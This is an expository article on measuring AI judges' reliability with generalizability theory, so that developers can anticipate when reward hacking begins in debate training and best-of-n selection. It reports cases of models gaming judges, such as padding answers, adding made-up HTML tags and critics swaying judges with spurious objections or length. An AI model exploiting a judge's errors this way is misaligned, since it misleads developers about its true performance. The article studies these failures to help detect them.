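# Measuring how reliable AI judges are before optimizing against them

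## AI judges of debates and what it means to optimize against them

An AI judge is a language model that reads text, usually another model's answer to a question, and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use these judges to compare systems, to pick the best of several outputs and, increasingly, to train new models. A program can check whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, but not whether an essay is well written or code will be easy to maintain, and people read too slowly to grade everything a model produces in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post for general readers, add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They expect today's AI systems to supply the training signal for the next generation.

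Training a model on an AI judge's scores makes them a target as well as a measurement. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. For example, an examiner's preference for neat handwriting does little harm until the pupils find out. Training is like letting those pupils sit the exam many thousands of times, because it gives the model many chances to learn what the judge favors.

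### Debate as a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for cases where a supervisor cannot tell whether an answer is right because the system that gave it knows more or reasons better. Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. Each debater is trained to raise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other's by the same amount.

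"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess only a small claim about passports instead of comparing two destinations. The debate has followed just one line of argument, but if both debaters play well, that line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game and counting the score.

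The method assumes that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. If that is true, the surest way to win is to give an honest answer and defend it. But if it is false because, for example, a confident tone persuades the judge, the training teaches debaters to sound confident.

The debaters' arguments are used only in training, and afterwards the system gives just its opening answer. Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, but because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. The judge in their own small experiment was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater, each committed in advance to a digit, took turns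 revealing pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. The lying debaters had still found a weakness in the judge. Its mistakes with random pixels were scattered over many digits, but the lies that succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so nobody could show the dark gap that proves a digit is not an 8.

In most recent experiments, the debaters have different roles, with a proposer offering an answer and a critic arguing against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on whether the proposer's answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of favourable votes and the critic received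 the rest, so six favourable votes gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues chose a weak judge to imitate a future in which an older model has to supervise a more capable one.

For comparison, the training was also run without the critic. In this single-answer setting, the judge reads only the proposer's solution, and the proposer collects the reward. There is no critic to point out flaws that the judge misses. But a critic also has its own incentive to mislead the judge. In trial runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

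### Two ways of optimizing against a judge

The simpler way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n selection. A model writes n answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the judge's scores to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Optimization pressure is how hard either method pushes for a high score. It grows with n in best-of-n selection and with the number of training steps in reinforcement learning.

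Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning by measuring how far the optimized outputs drift from those of the original model. In best-of-n, the drift grows only with the logarithm of n, since every candidate still comes from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the drift grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same drift can reflect such different amounts of optimization in the two methods that Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them, so there is no simple way to convert an n of 20 into a number of training steps.

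Best-of-n is still a popular stand-in for training because it takes little compute. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had a model write a large pool of answers to each question, then used that pool to calculate which answers selection at different strengths would choose. Against a lone judge on ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. But on a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Best-of-n treats every question separately, so it doesn't capture how a model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on the next.

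Both procedures rely on the judge's score, which can be high because an answer is good or because the judge has made a mistake in its favour. Suppose a model writes twenty answers and the judge wrongly gives the highest score to one of them. A random choice would pick that answer one time in twenty, but best-of-20 picks it every time. Reinforcement learning goes further and makes such answers more common. A more accurate judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but both procedures favour the answers that benefit from the remaining ones just as strongly.

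This is why optimization can help at first but hurt if taken too far. Gao and colleagues optimized against reward models, which are trained to predict the answer people would prefer and play much the same role as an AI judge. As optimization increased, true quality rose and then fell. An AI judge can fail in the same way even when it is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the correct answer to each school mathematics problem and scored a model's solutions from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply during training, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had started adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

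### Judge hacking and its onset

Judge hacking means raising the judge's score by exploiting its errors, so that the score diverges from true accuracy. A rising score doesn't prove hacking, because the model may be improving. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Hacking occurs when the bias grows while true quality stays the same or falls.

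The onset of hacking is the amount of optimization pressure at which hacking becomes measurable, and it depends on whether one measures the model's true accuracy or the judge's verdicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) takes the first approach. It defines over-optimization as the stretch in which further gains in the judge's score reduce true reward, so the onset is where true reward peaks. Kenton and colleagues instead track how well the judge's verdicts correlate with which answers are correct, and they speak of hacking when that correlation falls. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, so the run had an onset when measured by verdicts but not when measured by accuracy.

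Even with one definition, the date when hacking begins is somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the gap between biased and clean scores and the frequency of the rewarded habit passed a threshold. Across the six runs in which hacking appeared, the onset fell between step 68 and step 478. In one run, which had a bonus for a particular format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the choice of threshold.

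All this requires a ground truth hidden from the optimization, so many experiments use mathematics problems, which have reference answers, or code, which can be tested. Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of training and used them only to measure the results. They admit that this setup is artificial, because anyone who had the answers would train on them directly. Arcadia Alignment defends it by arguing that a method that fails on checkable tasks will almost certainly fail on others. But a method that succeeds on checkable tasks may still fail elsewhere. Checking answers against a key can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find plausible nonsense much harder to spot when it can't be exposed by a clear deduction. The onset in algebra may therefore be a poor guide to the onset in, say, open-ended research.

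### Consistent and wrong

An AI judge can be reliable without being valid. Its reliability is the share of variance in its scores that reflects stable differences between the things judged. Its scores are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure, which here is correctness. A judge that always prefers the longer of two answers gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pair, so its reliability is very high, but its scores measure length instead of correctness.

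Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the same point in *Reliability without Validity* with a judge that always picks the first answer. They also found milder cases among the judges that companies use. Two judges were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs but favoured one position more than 60% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

Some AI judges are also biased toward longer responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the decided comparisons, averaged over four judges, though some of the longer summaries may have been better. Norman and colleagues, using a different task and different instructions, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 judges.

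The same example separates three kinds of error that affect optimization very differently. The first is repeat noise, where the same judge gives different verdicts on the same input. If the two answers are almost equally long, for instance, the judge might pick one today and the other tomorrow. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared fifty pairs of answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. It was unanimous on 80% of the pairs, and the average rate of changed verdicts over all fifty was 6.4%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other judges at the same setting, and over 13% for both with the randomness turned up. Repeat noise averages out, so a developer can ask the judge several times and take the mean, as Kenton and colleagues do with their eight votes. Best-of-n may still favor an answer that got a lucky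 score, but the luck doesn't recur, so training has no consistent pattern to reinforce.

Suppose one judge favours longer answers and the others do not. This judge-specific error is stable, so asking the same judge again does not remove it. In the essay-scoring experiments in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), repetition made the estimate more precise but left it biased. A second judge helps because the two will disagree. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without improving them, three judges leaned towards the padded version and Anthropic's Claude leaned slightly against it. A model trained against only one of those three could learn to pad its answers.

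If every judge on a panel favours length, their shared error looks like agreement, and a unanimous verdict can falsely reassure a developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges carried about as much information as three and a half independent ones. Switching to other model families or prompt styles did not get rid of the shared mistakes, which can be found only by checking the judges' answers against ground truth.

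A model can also carry a judge's stable errors from one question to another, provided that they follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge accepted an isolated wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question and carried almost nothing over to new ones. When a judge rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A tendency to reject correct answers in a whole category also affected new questions. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the model then refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges shared that tendency.

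Yue and Vance could see the damage because they knew the capitals. A developer without ground truth sees only the judge's score, which rises even if the model is just learning to pad its answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that this developer cannot tell when hacking begins or which saved version of the model to keep. Waiting for obvious symptoms is risky because, according to Wang and colleagues, they often appear only after training has gone off course. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process counteracts it. They propose debate as a possible solution, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem for debate.

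A warning before training would therefore be very useful. For judges of single answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used a check made beforehand to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first, and roughly when. That check required knowing which answers the judge was wrong to accept. Reliability is easier to measure because it requires only repeated verdicts from several judges under varied conditions, and statisticians studying human examiners worked out long ago how to separate the sources of variation in such verdicts. Can a reliability measurement, which needs no answer key, predict when judge hacking will begin?

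## Splitting a judge's scores into signal and sources of error

To work as a warning, a reliability measurement has to separate repeat noise from judge-specific error. Classical test theory, the older way of studying examiners, can't separate the two because it treats each score as a true score plus one error term. A tired examiner's slip and a lasting dislike of one pupil's style both go into that term. Generalizability theory divides the error by source. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, credits the theory's defining account to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, which Brennan's 2001 textbook extended.

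### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart, such as pupils in an essay exam or, here, debates. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge model, the wording of the judge's instructions (the prompt) or the particular call, since the same judge may answer differently next time. The universe is the set of conditions that the investigator accepts as substitutes for one another. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, warns that a prompt reworded to add a criterion is a different instrument, so it doesn't belong in the same universe.

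A debate's universe score is the average score it would get from every judge in the universe, under every wording, over infinitely many calls. It replaces the true score of classical test theory, but because it is an average of the judges' scores, it includes any error they all share.

The facets in a study can be crossed or nested. They are crossed if every condition of one is paired with every condition of the other. In a clinical exam described in NCME's teaching slides, *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, the same two raters watched every student at all five stations. In a nested design, each condition of one facet has its own conditions of the other. For the TOEFL English test, for instance, different raters scored each combination of examinee and writing task.

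A developer who sends every debate to the same four judges has a crossed design. To save money, the developer could instead send each debate to one judge picked at random, which nests judges within debates. But then a low score could come from a weak debate or a harsh judge, and the developer couldn't tell which from the data. Repeat calls are always nested, because the third call on one debate doesn't correspond to the third call on another.

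### The model and its two studies

Suppose every debate p goes to every judge j under every prompt wording q, with several repeat calls for each combination. The score from one call is then a sum of effects:

score = μ + p + j + q + pj + pq + jq + pjq + e

Here μ is the overall average, and p is how far this debate's universe score lies above or below it. The effect j is how generously or harshly the judge scores in general, and q is how much the wording generally raises or lowers scores. The interaction pj is how much higher or lower this judge scores this particular debate than the judge's general harshness and the debate's universe score would predict. The other interactions work the same way, and e is the part of the score that changes from one call to the next.

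The theory defines these effects to be uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the scores. Each variance is a variance component, written σ²(p), σ²(pj) and so on. Repeat noise is σ²(e). Judge-specific error is mainly σ²(pj), plus any part of σ²(pjq) that appears only under a certain wording.

The work falls into two stages. A generalizability study, or G study, collects scores under varied conditions and estimates the components. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, without collecting new scores. The prediction relies on the fact that averaging over several independent conditions divides their variance by the number of conditions. With J judges, Q wordings and R repeat calls for each combination, the error that can change the ranking of debates has the variance

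σ²(δ) = σ²(pj)/J + σ²(pq)/Q + σ²(pjq)/(J×Q) + σ²(e)/(J×Q×R)

This is the relative error variance. The absolute error variance also includes effects that raise or lower all the debates together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(j)/J + σ²(q)/Q + σ²(jq)/(J×Q)

Each has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

dependability coefficient = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

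The generalizability coefficient suits best-of-n selection, where only the order of the outputs matters. A judge that scores every output half a point too low still picks the same winner. The dependability coefficient suits decisions that depend on the absolute score, such as accepting every answer that scores above 0.7.

A D study can show that money is better spent on more tasks than on more raters. Brennan gives the example of a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored pupils on five practical tasks. The raters agreed closely, but pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another, and the variance component for this pupil-by-task interaction (0.49) was larger than the one for pupils (0.30). The dependability coefficient was 0.70 with five tasks and three raters, which takes fifteen ratings per pupil, but it would be 0.80 with ten tasks and one rater, which takes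 only ten.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they add up to a total variance of 1.

| Component | What it reflects | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Debates (p) | Differences in universe score | 0.40 |
| Judges (j) | Differences in general harshness | 0.10 |
| Debate by judge (pj) | Judges ranking debates differently | 0.20 |
| Prompt wordings (q) | Some wordings drawing lower scores | 0.02 |
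| Debate by prompt (pq) | Wordings changing the ranking | 0.03 |
| Repeat noise (e) | Changes from call to call | 0.25 |

All other interactions are zero. With one call to one judge, the relative error variance is 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.25 = 0.48, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.40/0.88, or 0.45, so error makes up more than half of the variance that affects the ranking.

The developer could call the same judge eight times and average the scores, as Kenton and colleagues did with their eight votes. Repeat noise then falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. The debate-by-judge component stays at 0.20 because all eight calls come from the same judge. The coefficient rises to 0.40/0.661, or 0.60. With unlimited calls to this judge under this wording, it would reach only 0.63.

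The same eight calls give a more reliable score when they are split among different judges. With four judges called twice each, the debate-by-judge component shrinks to 0.05, and the coefficient is 0.78.

| Design (one prompt wording) | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One judge, eight calls | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Four judges, two calls each | 0.78 | 0.72 |
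| Eight judges, one call each | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The Spearman-Brown formula, a common shortcut for predicting how reliability grows with more measurements, overestimates the gain from calling the same judge repeatedly. It would turn the single-call 0.45 into 0.87 for eight calls. The formula holds only if every source of error shrinks with each new measurement, which is false when the calls share a judge. Brennan finds the same problem in the Californian data, where the formula predicts 0.82 with a second rater but the D study gives 0.72.

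Nesting, where each debate goes to one randomly chosen judge, would also lower the coefficient for a single call from 0.45 to 0.41, because differences in the judges' general harshness would add error to the ranking.

### Treating the judge as fixed

So far the judges have been a random facet, meaning they stand for many others the developer could have used. A fixed facet includes only the conditions in the study, and any repetition would use the same ones. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang show how the choice between fixed and random depends on the claim. Their raters scored 419 school texts on eight scales, such as organization and spelling. The scales are fixed if they cover everything the investigator means by text quality, and random if they are a sample of the scales someone might have written.

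In training, the same judge usually scores every output. The universe score is then the debate's average score from that judge, including any bias the judge has for or against that debate. The debate-by-judge component therefore counts as signal instead of error. For eight calls to one judge, the signal becomes 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, the error falls to about 0.06, and the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

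The judge has not improved. The 0.91 correctly indicates that this judge would rank the debates in much the same way if it scored them again, but a third of what now counts as signal, 0.20 out of 0.60, is judge-specific error that an optimizer can learn.

Brennan, drawing on work by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, shows that the coefficient for the wider universe equals the coefficient for the narrow one multiplied by the share of the narrow signal that carries over. In the example, 0.91 × 0.67 gives about 0.60. A judge with larger quirks can therefore look more reliable when treated as fixed. If the judge's quirks grew from 0.20 to 0.50, its coefficient as a fixed judge would rise to 0.94, while its coefficient as a sample from the universe would fall to 0.42.

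This can mislead a developer choosing between designs. For the three designs with eight calls, the coefficient with fixed judges is 0.91 for one judge, 0.88 for four and 0.87 for eight, the reverse of the order in the table. A developer who picked the design with the most repeatable scores would choose the single judge, which leaves the most judge-specific error for training to exploit.

The component measures only the size of these quirks. A judge that wrongly likes twenty unrelated debates could have the same debate-by-judge variance as one that likes every debate with a numbered list. Best-of-n can exploit both kinds of quirk, but training gains more from the second, which carries over to new questions, as Yue and Vance found. A large component suggests there is something to exploit, but finding out whether it follows a pattern requires examining the debates.

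A developer who tests only one judge gets the fixed-judge coefficient without having chosen it. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and discusses it for automated essay scorers. With a single scorer, σ²(p) and σ²(pj) always appear as a sum, here 0.60, and no analysis of the same data can separate them. Adding essays doesn't help, and neither does repeating the study with a different single scorer and averaging the results, because each study has the same fault. Brennan recommends an extra study in which at least two scorers rate the same essays. This study can be smaller than the main one.

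Using a single prompt wording has the same effect. If both the wording and the judge are fixed, the eight-call coefficient reaches 0.95. A developer would get this value by collecting two sets of eight calls and correlating their averages, a natural way to check a judge.

Kishore shows how large the gap can be, using simulated scores with known variances. In the simulation, three model raters scored 120 written requests five times under each of four prompt wordings. For any one model and wording, agreement between runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. The generalizability coefficient for a single call, with models and wordings treated as random, was 0.74. Four more runs raised it only to 0.78, while one call to each of the three models gave 0.87. These figures depend on the variances Kishore set, and for real judges the variances have to be estimated from data.

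### Shared error inside the signal

Adding judges shrinks the debate-by-judge component but not σ²(p), which includes any error the judges share. Suppose the debate effect p is the sum of two parts, one that reflects correctness and one that reflects a bias toward confident answers shared by every judge. If the two parts are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the 0.40 in the example might be 0.30 for correctness and 0.10 for confidence, or the reverse. The coefficient for four judges called twice is 0.78 in both cases.

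No design can separate correctness from the shared error, because every judge, wording and call adds the same error to a given debate. With enough judges, wordings and calls, the coefficient approaches 1 and the average score becomes almost perfectly reproducible, but correctness would account for 75% of the score's variance in one case and 25% in the other.

Kishore's simulation includes an error of this kind. All three models favored longer responses more than the simulated human raters did. With four wordings and three models, the generalizability coefficient was 0.93, and the models' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias showed only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with response length. The signal variance was 1.09 for the models and 0.87 for the humans, and part of the models' larger signal variance came from length.

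Some shared errors are easier to catch. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, recommends swapping the order of two answers, since a judge that favours the first position will then pick a different answer. This works without an answer key because the order is not part of either answer, so the developer can vary it as a facet. Because length and tone are part of the answer, testing for bias towards them requires answers of known quality, or pairs that differ only in length or tone.

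### Comparing answers to the same question

The choice of object matters as much as the choice of facets. Best-of-n selects among answers to the same question, so differences between questions don't affect which answer wins. If a question is easy and every answer to it gets an extra 0.3 points, the winner is still the same. But a study that pools debates on different questions, such as one debate on each of several hundred, counts those differences as signal when it measures how reliably the judges tell debates apart.

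*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each question, and Landesberg compared its scores with a set of reference scores. Differences between questions made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Removing each question's average lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.47 to 0.27.

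Selection depends on the weaker correlation, the one within questions. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg expects reinforcement learning to depend on the same within-question differences, but did not measure this.

Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Landesberg splits the covariance between the judge's verdicts J and the reference verdicts O, where X is the question:

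Cov(J, O) = Cov(E[J|X], E[O|X]) + E[Cov(J, O|X)]

The first term on the right compares the averages for each question, and the second averages the agreement within each question. A judge can do well on the first term by recognising which questions have an obvious winner, even if it guesses whenever the answers are close.

In generalizability theory's terms, answers are nested within questions, and the debate component splits into one part for differences between questions and another for differences between answers to the same question. Suppose that 0.30 of the invented 0.40 lies between questions, 0.10 lies between answers to the same question, and all the error arises at the level of the answer. With four judges called twice each, the coefficient for choosing between answers is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.111), or 0.47, compared with 0.78 in the pooled study. With a single call to one judge, it is 0.17.

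A study meant to predict judge hacking should therefore include several competing debates on each question, preferably defending different answers, and measure reliability within questions. The reliability coefficient depends on the debates as well as the judge, so if training makes a model's answers more alike, it falls even though the judge has not changed.

### Estimating the components

The classical way to estimate the components is analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Take a study with one prompt wording, J judges and R calls for each pair of debate and judge. The analysis computes three mean squares, which are averages of squared differences, scaled to allow for the size of the study. They describe how much scores vary between repeat calls, between debate-judge pairs once the general effects of debate and judge are removed, and between the averages of the debates. Their expected values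 are

MS(e) = σ²(e)

MS(pj) = σ²(e) + R×σ²(pj)

MS(p) = σ²(e) + R×σ²(pj) + J×R×σ²(p)

A fourth value, for the judges' averages, gives σ²(j) in the same way. With five judges, two calls each and the invented components, the first three values would be 0.25, 0.65 and 4.95, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by two gives 0.20 for the debate-by-judge component. Subtracting the second from the third and dividing by ten gives 0.43 for the debate component. The true figure is 0.40. The extra 0.03 is the debate-by-prompt component, which a study with a single prompt wording can't separate from the debate component.

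If each judge scores each debate only once, there is no MS(e), and the analysis can only estimate the sum of judge-specific error and repeat noise, here 0.45. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about models answering test questions, where one attempt isn't enough to tell a real weakness from bad luck. Finding out what an optimizer could learn requires at least two calls to each judge for each debate.

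Because the method works by subtraction, it sometimes gives a negative variance estimate. If MS(pj) were 0.23 and MS(e) were 0.25, the estimate for debate by judge would be −0.01. A true variance can't be negative, so this usually means that the true value or the sample is small. According to NCME, analysts often replace such estimates with zero in the D study, and a larger sample may solve the problem. Such a zero is weak evidence that judge-specific error is absent, but if analysts treat it as the true value, the D study will predict that one judge is as good as four.

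Restricted maximum likelihood, the usual modern alternative, finds the components that best explain the data, and standard software restricts them to zero or more. For complete, balanced data, it normally gives the same estimates as ANOVA unless an ANOVA estimate is negative. It can also handle missing ratings, which are common because judges sometimes return replies that a program can't read. In Kishore's simulation, the two methods' estimates matched to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

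Neither method makes up for a shortage of judges. Kishore estimated the variance in harshness between models at 0.077, but with only three models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the response-by-model interaction was much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 responses contributed to it. But that calculation assumes that response-specific deviations are equally large for every model, and three models are too few to check this. If a fourth judge's deviations were far larger, the interval would not reflect that. Kishore suggests either reporting the intervals or treating the models as fixed and claiming less.

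When a judge gives binary verdicts, its repeat noise depends on how close the debate is. If it accepts an answer with probability P, the variance from one call to the next is P(1−P). This is 0.25 when the judge is equally likely to accept or reject, and less than 0.05 when it accepts 95% of the time, so a single figure for repeat noise averages over close and clear debates. A judge that accepts almost everything will also look consistent from call to call, even if its few rejections are random. Averaging several votes gives a finer scale but does not make the noise equal across debates.

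Stanford AIMS Lab describes an alternative that models the log-odds of acceptance, ln(P/(1−P)), where effects can be added without exceeding the limits of 0 and 1. The components then describe the judge's underlying tendency to accept, separately from the randomness of each verdict. Reliability calculated on this scale excludes that randomness, so it can be much higher than reliability calculated from the verdicts themselves, and the two are not comparable. The many-facet Rasch model also uses log-odds, in its case to estimate how severe each judge is.

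## What variance studies of AI judges have found

Several groups have run G studies, or something close to them, on AI judges. The variance percentages they report can't be compared directly, because some groups measured how well judges tell single answers apart, while others measured how well judges tell whole AI systems apart after averaging over many questions. An error that dominates one kind of score can be negligible in the other.

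### Disagreement about particular answers

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges classify 141 chatbot responses to hazardous requests as safe or unsafe. Each judge evaluated every response eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

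The first result is a breakdown of the variance in the average safety rating over all 141 items. Differences in the judges' general harshness contributed 43.8%, differences between items within a hazard category 20.8%, item-by-judge disagreement 16.7%, and prompt-by-judge interaction 12.4%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. The three judge-related terms together contributed 73%. That share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of the three judges, so the result did not depend on a single unusual judge.

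An item here is a request with its response, so item-by-judge disagreement is the same as the debate-by-judge component. Averaging over 141 items divides this component by 141 but does not change the component for judges' general harshness. Multiplying back by 141 gives an item-by-judge component for a single verdict that is about fifty times as large as the harshness component. An earlier version of the paper analyzed single verdicts directly and attributed 44% of their variance to item-by-judge disagreement and 22% to differences between items. Best-of-n and training both act on single answers, so the breakdown for single verdicts is the relevant one for judge hacking.

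The judges rated 94% of the responses safe, and nearly all the variance in their ratings came from the few borderline cases. If the collection had included more plainly unsafe responses, disagreement between judges would probably have made up a smaller share of the variance, because more of it would have come from differences between responses that the judges agreed on.

To test whether the weakest judge caused the disagreement, since the original panel mixed GPT-4o with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Messing repeated the exercise on 24 items with panels of models similar in ability. Item-by-judge disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance among three leading commercial models, 28.3% among three open-weight models and 23.8% in the original panel. These figures are rough, given that the original panel's share was 44% on the full set, but they don't support the idea that better judges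 agree more.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven AI raters with two trained humans on 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI raters. The AI raters differed less than the humans in overall harshness but disagreed more about how the students ranked. Some of that disagreement may be random variation that would appear even if the same model scored the same essay twice, which the study design could not separate out. The AI raters were also models that are now long out of date, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

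The errors in Kishore's simulated ratings rank in the same order, with the response-by-model interaction accounting for 9.5% of the variance and run-to-run variation for 6.7%. Because the ratings are simulated, they are not evidence about real judges. In the D study, four calls to one model, each with a different prompt wording, gave a coefficient of 0.84. Four calls spread over two models and two wordings gave 0.88.

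### Why rotating judges beats using all of them

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's score on a whole benchmark. It used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation questions. Each of three models answered every question ten times, and five judges scored every answer from 1 to 10, for 12,000 scores in all.

Suppose a benchmark has n questions and m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a pool of T score every answer. The variance of the model's average score is

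σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(n×m) + σ²(residual)/(n×m×K) + (σ²(judge)/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The first three terms shrink as questions are added. The last term, judge bias, depends only on how many judges the developer uses. It disappears when the developer uses the whole pool (K = T), because Zhu and colleagues define bias as a judge's distance from the pool's average. With 80 questions, one answer each and one judge, judge bias made up more than 94% of the variance for all three models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of them, judge bias was 0.947 out of a total variance of 0.988.

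The analysis treats each model separately, so its judge term combines a judge's general harshness with any tendency to favor or disfavor that model. Uniform harshness would not affect a ranking, but a single judge's bias could vary by as much as 1.7 points from one model to another. As a judge, Qwen gave its own answers the highest average score, 8.02, ahead of 7.91 for GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers 8.67 and Qwen's 6.10.

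A developer who can make five judge calls per question can use them in three ways. All five judges can score one answer. The model can write five answers, each scored by a judge picked at random. Or the model can write five answers and the judges can rotate, so that each judge scores exactly one; this option gives the paper its name. The table below gives the variance formula for each option with B calls per question, leaving out the question term, which is the same for all three. The last two columns apply the formulas to the estimated components for B = 5, with the results multiplied by 1,000.

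| Strategy | Variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All T judges on each answer | (T×σ²(answer) + σ²(residual))/(n×B) | 7.04 | 2.36 |
| One random judge per answer | (σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(residual))/(n×B) | 6.75 | 2.45 |
| Rotation | (σ²(answer) + σ²(residual))/(n×B) | 4.38 | 1.60 |

Having all the judges score the same answer cancels their biases but uses every available judge call on one answer, which may be unusually good or bad. Assigning judges at random covers five answers but may pick the most lenient judge three times. Rotating the judges also covers five answers and uses each judge equally often. Even with one answer per question, a developer can rotate the judges across questions without making more judge calls than a single-judge evaluation would.

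Rotating judges works much better for benchmarks than for best-of-n. It cancels bias in the average, but each answer's score is still biased by the one judge that gave it, so in best-of-n every judge on the panel has to score every candidate.

### More questions cannot replace more judges

A common response to noisy results is to add questions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why that stops working. The study collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on questions from four sets. Nine judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The object of measurement is the system s, so the relative error variance with I questions, J judges and R repeat calls is

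σ²(si)/I + σ²(sj)/J + σ²(sij)/(I×J) + σ²(e)/(I×J×R)

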